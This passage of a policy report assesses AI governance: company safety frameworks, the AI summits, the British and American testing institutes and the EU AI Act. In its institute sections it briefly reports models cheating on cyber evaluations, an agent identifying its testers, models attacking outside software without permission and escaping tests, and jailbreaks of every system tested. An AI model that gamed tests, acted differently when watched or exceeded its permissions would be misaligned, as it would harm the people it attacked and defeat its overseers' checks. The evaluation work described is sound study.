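By the end of 2025 there were 12 frameworks. Three existed before the commitments made at the Seoul summit, so at most nine, or 75%, can be due to Seoul. If the Seoul summit was itself half due to attention to the stakes of AGI, by way of the Bletchley summit, that attention accounts for at most about 38% of the frameworks. Even this may be too high for the largest developers, because European and Californian rules would have made them write something similar within a year or so, and Seoul mainly made them do it sooner. On the other hand, legislators based their rules on frameworks that companies had already published, and it is hard to say what rules they would have written without them.

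### What the frameworks commit anyone to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The low scores partly reflect a severe standard, since aviation has had decades to learn from its crashes. More awkwardly for the companies, any of them could score 54% by copying the best provision that a competitor had already adopted on each criterion.

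The documents were weakest on points central to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to tell whether a threshold has been breached, but an outsider could not do so with most of these documents. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing, without making clear who could order a pause. Google noted that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, and Meta limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable".

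These scores rate documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. In November 2025 xAI was one of two companies reporting that they had put most of their framework into practice, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025). Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to share test results but had released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. The graders also have an interest in the scores, because their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that came third.

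Later grades were slightly better for the leading companies. For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven reviewers to assess nine companies. On safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Mistral failed, and the institute was still urging it to publish a full framework well over a year after the deadline. Z.ai had not published one. The reviewers also found that four of the leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

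Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its fears. The institute also organised the pause letter. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models openly, because businesses that use those models can add their own safeguards. That may be a fair complaint about the benchmark scores, but it does not explain why a company that promised to publish a framework has not done so. SaferAI used a different method and also ranked Anthropic and OpenAI highest while giving every company low marks, so the overall results do not depend on one organisation's judgement.

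By the definition used here, the frameworks are a small governance gain. They let outsiders see what a company says it will do and sometimes catch it doing something else, but they give no outsider the power to stop it. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current documents are more useful for a company's internal planning than for holding it to account.

### The International AI Safety Report

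The scientific report announced at Bletchley has lasted better than the rest of the agenda. Bengio chairs it, the British institute provides the secretariat, and about 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate representatives to an advisory panel. An interim version came out for Seoul in May 2024. The first full edition, with 96 contributing experts, followed in January 2025, just before Paris, and the second, with more than 100, in February 2026, just before New Delhi. The report collects the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. Its obvious model is the UN's climate panel, although governments approve that panel's summary line by line.

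There is little evidence that governments have used the International AI Safety Report. The expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI cited it in 2025, and the group's work fed into the state's law. The governments that met in New Delhi did not mention it in their declaration, although the new edition had appeared about two weeks earlier. The report does give ministers an answer, backed by many governments' nominees, when they hear that the risks are pure speculation. Since the governments at Bletchley commissioned the report, the surge of attention should get about as much credit for it as for the Bletchley summit itself. The UN might eventually have produced a rough equivalent.

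### Paris, New Delhi and the turn to investment

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, leaving "safety" out of the name. President Emmanuel Macron announced about €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it private and foreign money for data centres. The European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, including €20 billion for a few very large computing sites. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.

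The United States and Britain then refused to sign the closing statement, for different reasons. The United States objected to international rules that might hold back its companies. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address hard questions about national security, but many observers suspected that it did not want to antagonize the new American administration.

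Both countries signed again in New Delhi, but the text had much less in it to object to. At Bletchley, governments had called it especially urgent to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In the corresponding sentence, the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) calls it important to deepen understanding of "the potential security aspects". The declaration never uses the words "risk" or "safety". In return for the weaker text, the organisers got three times as many countries to sign as at Bletchley, including Russia and a dozen African states.

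The new company commitments, on usage data and languages, did not address severe risks. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people in the corridors had discussed loss of control more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected centralised oversight and encouraged other countries to build on American technology. On the sidelines, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip supply meant to counter China, although the summits had begun as a way of including China.

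Nolan also lists expected and pledged investments. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. The conglomerate Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035. These figures cover different periods, so they should not be added together. If Reliance and Adani spend at an even pace, only about $50 billion of their pledges will fall within the minister's two years. Microsoft's plan to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030 builds on $17.5 billion it committed to India the year before.

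Probably little of this investment counts as acceleration. Companies save up announcements for events that presidents attend, and France already ran a yearly event, Choose France, for such announcements. The summits therefore likely added only a small share of the money, though nobody seems to have measured it. A data centre in Gujarat or near Paris may also serve customers of existing models without speeding the development of more capable ones. According to Nolan, the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Companies in those countries did not need a summit to make them build.

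The Paris summit served both governance and acceleration. Its date was the deadline that made companies publish their safety frameworks, and in the same week Macron used it to announce €109 billion in AI investment, including data centres. The summit's contribution to each outcome needs to be assessed separately, and on the evidence here it did more to produce the frameworks than to produce the data centres.

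### What is left to point to

Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. The summits' achievements so far are a dozen company frameworks of uneven quality, two full editions of the scientific report and a handful of government testing institutes, all of which go back to Bletchley or Seoul. The two later summits added signatures and money, but the companies that build frontier models made no new promises at them about severe risks. These results are modest for four meetings of heads of government, but better than the usual dismissal of summits as talk suggests, since several of the frameworks would otherwise have appeared later or not at all.

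The most valuable summit promise may be one that governments let drop. In May 2024, ministers set out to work on thresholds that governments would agree on together. Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, provided that their rivals in several countries stopped too, on terms that everyone could verify. The Future of Life Institute observes that neither company has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Thresholds agreed between governments would have defined the trigger.

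## What government AI safety institutes delivered

Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes around the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and both institutes still test models three years later. How much they improve governance depends on whether developers submit their best models before release and whether anyone has to act on the results.

### Money, staff and legal standing

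AISI grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023, according to *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a survey of the institutes as of 2024 by the think tank CFG. When the taskforce's chair arrived in June 2023, the science department had one AI researcher. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and it now says it has over 100 technical staff. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the task of building evidence that later policy and regulation could use.

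The American institute began with President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but kept the institute.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. The same article reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center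 for AI Safety* (2026) compares the regular $10 million with a British budget about eight times as large. Both ratios put AISI's budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the British science department, with no statute of its own | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
| Yearly budget | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
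| Staff | Over 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

Neither institute is established by statute, so either government could shrink or reorganise its own at short notice. Britain has promised to hold AISI's yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030, while CAISI must get its money from Congress every year. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the committee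 that money matters because the people who can test these models could easily earn more in industry.

Both institutes have changed names, but their work changed less than the announcements suggested. In February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "safety" with "security" in his institute's name. Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* quotes his assurance that the institute's work would not change, though his department added that it would not work on bias or free speech. Four months later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, which became CAISI, and complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that the US institute's main role stayed more or less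 the same. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* describes Trump's later order to replace "artificial intelligence" with that term. After the order, CAISI was renamed again, and by October 2026 it was CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The timing test showed that attention may have helped create both AISI and CAISI. They look for dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that few ministers would pay to study unless they expected AI to become very powerful. A fair guess is that attention to the stakes of AGI accounts for about 70% of AISI, the same share as for Bletchley's agenda. For CAISI it is probably nearer 50%, because NIST already worked on AI standards and would have done some testing anyway.

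### The other institutes and their network

Other countries set up smaller institutes. Japan put its institute inside a government agency for information technology in February 2024. Singapore gave the job to its Digital Trust Centre, which started in 2022 with a grant of S$50 million (about US$37 million). Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 inside a state electronics laboratory, and India announced one in January 2025 that spreads its work among universities. The EU's AI Office does some of the same work but, unlike the others, also enforces a law.

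Governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its members mostly share testing methods. In 2025 they practised testing AI agents together. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants cared less about the models' scores than about learning how to run such tests. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agree on and questions they have not settled, and AISI reports that the network met again in Seoul that July. The shared methods are useful to countries that could never get early access to an American model, but the network has not given them that access.

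### How a pre-release evaluation works

A government test of an unreleased model goes through roughly these steps:

1. The developer signs a voluntary agreement. CAISI's predecessor announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.
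2. Some time before the launch, the developer gives the institute access to the model. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency explains that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.
3. Testers measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry. They may also attack the safeguards, to find out how hard it is to get dangerous help from the version that customers will use.
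4. The institute returns its findings to the developer and shares them inside government. In the United States, a group of experts from several agencies, the TRAINS Taskforce, gives feedback and may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified settings.
5. The developer decides what to fix and when to launch. The institute may publish a report, the developer may summarise the findings in its own documentation, or nobody may publish anything.

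A model with its safeguards on will refuse many dangerous requests, so a low score could mean either that it lacks the skill or that it refused the request. Removing the safeguards shows which is true. It also shows what someone could do with the model if they stole it or got around its refusals.

A model's capability is hard to measure. AISI tests hacking with short puzzles and with simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long series of steps in the right order. Models do better with more computing power, so capping it can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI found cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to read through what the model did before they trust its score. In another experiment, an agent inside a closed test environment worked out AISI's name and the identity of one of its staff. A model that can tell who is testing it might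 behave differently during the test.

Private firms can do much of this testing, but a government can add secret intelligence about what attackers are trying to do. AISI gives this as one reason for states to have their own evaluators. Because the intelligence is secret, published results will tend to leave out what only a government could add.

### What the institutes have produced

By 5 May 2026, when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST does not report pre-release and post-release tests separately, so the number of pre-release tests is unknown. The total also cannot be compared with AISI's count of more than 30 leading models tested by the end of 2025, because one model can go through several evaluations.

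Few of CAISI's evaluations are public. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI has since published assessments of several Chinese models. It also writes guidance for other evaluators. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a draft that NIST released for comment in November 2026, deals with "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

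AISI publishes far more. In April 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for free, and it later added dozens of ready-made tests. Inspect may be its most durable product, since outsiders can keep using it even if AISI loses its funding or its access to models.

AISI also pays for research by others. In April 2025 it awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for work on making society more resilient to AI. The Alignment Project, which funds research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, chose its first 60 projects in February 2026. By then, AISI and its partners had put together £27 million.

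AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combines two years of tests. Models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. In 2025, one model also completed a task that would normally need up to ten years' experience. Models' success rate on software jobs that take a person an hour rose from below 5% to more than 40%. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, equivalent to growing about 2.8-fold a year.

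Within months, in May 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had beaten its earlier trend. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. In September, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and found that, in simulations, the model attacked other parties' software without permission more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

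Some of this work bears on decisions facing legislators. In mid-2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. A rule that makes a closed model safe therefore gives defenders perhaps half a year before a model with similar abilities is available to everyone. In October AISI tested one possible remedy, removing dangerous material from the training data, on biology models. The method worked, but further training could undo it.

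### What changed because of the tests

The best evidence that the institutes affected products comes from the companies. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that CAISI found. These lists show that the companies at least received the findings and took them seriously. They don't prove that the companies fixed every flaw, or that their own staff would have missed them. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* claims that AISI's findings strengthen safeguards in real systems, but the government runs AISI and has an interest in saying so.

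One of AISI's own measurements gives the claim some support. The time its staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. That is a real improvement, but several hours won't stop a patient attacker, and AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested. The companies also had their own reasons to improve, including angry customers and bad publicity, so AISI can claim only part of the gain.

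Launches that an institute's findings delayed or altered are harder to find. In 2026 the US government put export controls on Mythos and Fable and held up GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on a struggle between presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and the test results had little influence. The government showed that it can stop a release, but the powers it used belong to officials outside CAISI.

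Neither Britain nor the United States legally requires developers to undergo its institute's tests. Britain still has no law on frontier models that could make use of AISI's results. In the United States, CAISI has found a route to influence through government purchasing. *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* (Smith, 2026) describes its agreement with GSA, the agency that buys for the federal government. CAISI supplies methods for assessing AI tools on USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and compare them. Vendors can ignore these assessments less easily than they could ignore advice alone, because the federal government is such a large customer.

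The institutes may have mattered most because they existed early. The White House began to reconsider its hands-off approach in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous for a public release. Cybersecurity Dive describes the new testing agreements as a significant reversal. A better model drove that change, and probably would have without any earlier warnings. But the officials who wanted tests in 2026 already had an office with trained staff and agreements to build on, which is the kind of legacy Downs expected an alarm to leave. If nobody had founded the institutes in 2023, these officials would have had to start about two and a half years later.

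The institutes' influence is limited because developers take part voluntarily and can launch a model even if it does badly in tests. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by firms they select. This overlooks the institutes, but it exaggerates only slightly, since a company that can withhold its model has also selected its government tester. The testing also carries risks. In 2026, AISI had to halt a set of cyber tests after AI agents took what its *Incident Report* calls sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

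### The access dispute of autumn 2026

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. It had given American testers access before the launch but declined to give it to AISI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. The Financial Times, citing British officials, linked the decision to a wider shift toward protectionism among American technology companies.

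AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He said Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI was in daily contact with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it.

The dispute widened on 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by publication. A senior American official defended the practice to Politico, saying that these were American companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

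Whether the White House also caused the first refusal is uncertain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the American request. But according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. Astra adds to the doubt, because if the policy already covered every new model, either American testers finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too, or the government made an exception.

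On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had kept its access. He said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports his account of the negotiations, which ran from a meeting of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York. The Telegraph, which first reported the White House's change of mind, credited Narayan's lobbying.

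The Indian Express noted that Narayan did not name all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers had also never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, which made it easy to say that it had kept access. Narayan was asked how long the arrangement would last, and he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

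The uncertainty lasted about six weeks, from the launch of Mythos 5.1 to Narayan's speech. In that time, Anthropic and OpenAI launched at least four models that AISI may not have seen beforehand. AISI faced this uncertainty even though it is the best-funded body of its kind and has the largest published record. Its budget is secure until 2030, but its access to American models depends on the goodwill of a few companies and a foreign government.

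### Testing and national competition

The dispute and CAISI's official duties both support a broader objection, that governments now use the institutes to get ahead of other countries. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, those duties include evaluating "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping ensure American dominance of international standards. The Commerce Department gave the centre the same duties when it renamed it in June 2025. Resisting other countries' rules works against governance, so at least one part of CAISI's job counts towards acceleration.

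The choice of what to publish supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it later assessed GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Yet in July AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, which found that it trailed the leading American models in cyber skills. The government therefore released a report on a Chinese model while similar reports on American models stayed unpublished.

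Part of this has a less political explanation. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, so CAISI can test them without asking permission and isn't bound by a confidentiality agreement. It is also reasonable to check a foreign model for hidden back doors before federal agencies use it. Neither point explains why the reports on American models stopped when they did. The Associated Press found in November that Congress had been asking about this since August.

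The centre still publishes some research, although the Associated Press also wrote that it had stopped. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of AI-related risks in chemistry that it developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The centre has also published advice on responding to incidents during training and testing, as well as the November draft on uplift. It continues to publish guidance on how to test models but seldom publishes the results of its own tests.

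Evaluations of Chinese models could influence policy on the AI race with China, but in either direction. An official who learns that Kimi K3 is behind may conclude that America has time to be careful, while another might notice that the lag of open-weight models has shortened and demand more speed. No public evidence links either conclusion to a particular evaluation, so it would be wrong to blame the institutes for much acceleration. Britain has also mixed its aims. When Kyle renamed AISI, he announced an agreement with Anthropic to promote economic growth, which gave the government a commercial interest in a company whose models it tests.

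Defenders of the institutes reply that security testing is why they survived. Trump cancelled the order that created the American one and could have closed it the same week. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, attributed its survival to support from both parties, industry and the public for keeping America ahead while watching what the technology can do. A year later the House committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) added support from the free-market right. An office devoted to AI bias or loss of control would have had far fewer supporters in Washington. Much of the technical work is also the same whatever the motive, because a test of whether a model can break into a network produces the same result whether officials are worried about China or runaway AI.

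The reply is convincing about CAISI's survival but much less so about its independence. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* passed on a report in October that three senior officials would move there, and the Associated Press found in November that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring CAISI more money and a voice in decisions, which it lacked when the government blocked Mythos. Both could be right, but outsiders will have little way to tell while the reports on American models stay unpublished.

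## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and fine a developer that refuses, whereas AISI depends on developers' goodwill. The Commission's powers come from the EU AI Act, which mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Act covers frontier models in a single chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office supervises compliance with it.

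### What developers have to do

European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every "provider", the law's term for a company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market:

- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for obeying EU copyright law;
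- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

A developer that releases its model under a free licence and publishes the weights is exempt from the first two obligations, unless the model carries "systemic risk".

The systemic-risk class is meant for frontier models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that total in about 29 days. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger, so the Commission can also add a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

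Developers of these models have further duties under the law's Article 55, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses to the EU. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its hardware from intruders. The risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers do not need the Commission's permission to launch a model.

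### The Code of Practice

The law doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts wrote more detailed guidance in a voluntary code, published in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models. Its signatories write a safety framework, much as companies promised to do in Seoul, and send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before releasing it. If a model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, they have five days to report it.

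Companies can show that they comply with the law in other ways, but signing the general-purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice makes this easier. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) to focus on whether signatories follow the code. It must also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code of practice. By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Decoder reported that Google signed but warned that the Act and the code might slow Europe's development and use of AI.

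Meta refused to sign the code of practice, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as other companies that have not signed. The code therefore covers most of the leading American developers but none of the large Chinese ones. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe.

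### How the chapter got into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It had no rules for models without a particular purpose, which did not fit this scheme. France, which chaired the member states' negotiations in early 2022, suggested extending some of the rules for high-risk uses to general-purpose systems. The Future of Life Institute was lobbying for something similar at the time. The member states' ambassadors agreed on a similar text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

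So the surge did not start the effort to regulate general-purpose AI. But the ambassadors' text left the requirements to a later Commission decision and had no special class for the most powerful models. In April 2023, a few weeks after the pause letter, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the Act, published a reply. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they promised rules specifically for the models underneath products like ChatGPT. Parliament adopted such rules that June.

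This is better evidence of influence than most campaigners can offer, because the legislators named the warning they were answering and then did what they had promised. They may have planned much of it already, since they had to reopen the subject over the winter because of ChatGPT. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to Parliament and offered European AI start-ups time on the EU's supercomputers.

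The chapter was nearly dropped two months later, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models govern themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. All three countries had just signed the Bletchley Declaration. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had lobbied hard for this proposal. Mistral's adviser Cédric O had been France's digital minister until the previous year. The companies argued that the law should regulate products, not the underlying technology, because heavy duties on models would leave Europe dependent on American companies.

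The surge of attention to AI helped produce both the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and one of its most effective opponents, Mistral. The company was founded in April 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks, when investors were looking for a European rival to OpenAI.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023 that kept binding duties for all providers but reserved the heaviest ones for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that figure, while Mistral's models were well below it, so the strictest rules at first applied almost entirely to American companies.

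Attention alone would probably not have produced these rules, since Britain and the United States passed no law on frontier models in 2023. The EU already had a bill halfway through its legislature, which gave it what Kingdon called a policy window. Attention to the stakes of AGI deserves perhaps 60% of the credit for the systemic-risk duties, which appear in no draft from before ChatGPT. It probably deserves no more than 20% for the duties on documentation and copyright. Whether or not anyone expected AGI, publishers wanted to know if developers had used their work, and businesses that built on the models wanted to know what they were buying.

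### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalize violations until a year later. In the meantime, the AI Office held technical talks with developers. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, still calls these talks the "first tool of choice". If they fail, the Commission can request information, evaluate the model, require safeguards, and finally restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market.

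The Commission can also impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports a higher maximum, 7%, for companies that break the Act's new ban on "nudification" apps.

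The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal talks.

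A year after the duty began, more than 30 companies still had no summary, which suggests that many developers had paid little attention to the chapter. Some may not have been late, however, because companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, as EUbusiness notes.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) links the requests to cyberattacks that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had carried out during tests. The Commission was still reviewing the replies that month, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. No fine, recall or finding of infringement against a model developer seems to have followed by early December.

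The Commission's language had meanwhile become much tougher. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

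Virkkunen was cooler toward the industry's warnings, telling reporters that talk of AI wiping out humanity could be part of the companies' marketing. She added that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not sell it. Attention to the stakes of AGI helped shape the rules she enforces, but she can enforce them without accepting the most extreme claims.

The incidents exposed a gap in the law. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, and the models that attacked other companies were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply. A Commission official replied that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU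 market, as happened with Hugging Face. If a court accepts this reading, the Commission can act only after a model has escaped.

A developer can also use a powerful model internally for months without selling it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises guidelines under which the rules still apply if the model is essential for providing a product or service to others. That might cover a model that writes the developer's commercial software, but no court has ruled on this.

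Even where the law is clear, the AI Office may not have enough people to apply it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models by 2030. The office can call on a panel of 60 independent scientists, including Bengio, who helped draft the code's safety chapter.

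### What the Omnibus delayed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to soften and postpone parts of the Act. The resulting law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the postponed duties would have begun. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the official reasons.

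| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
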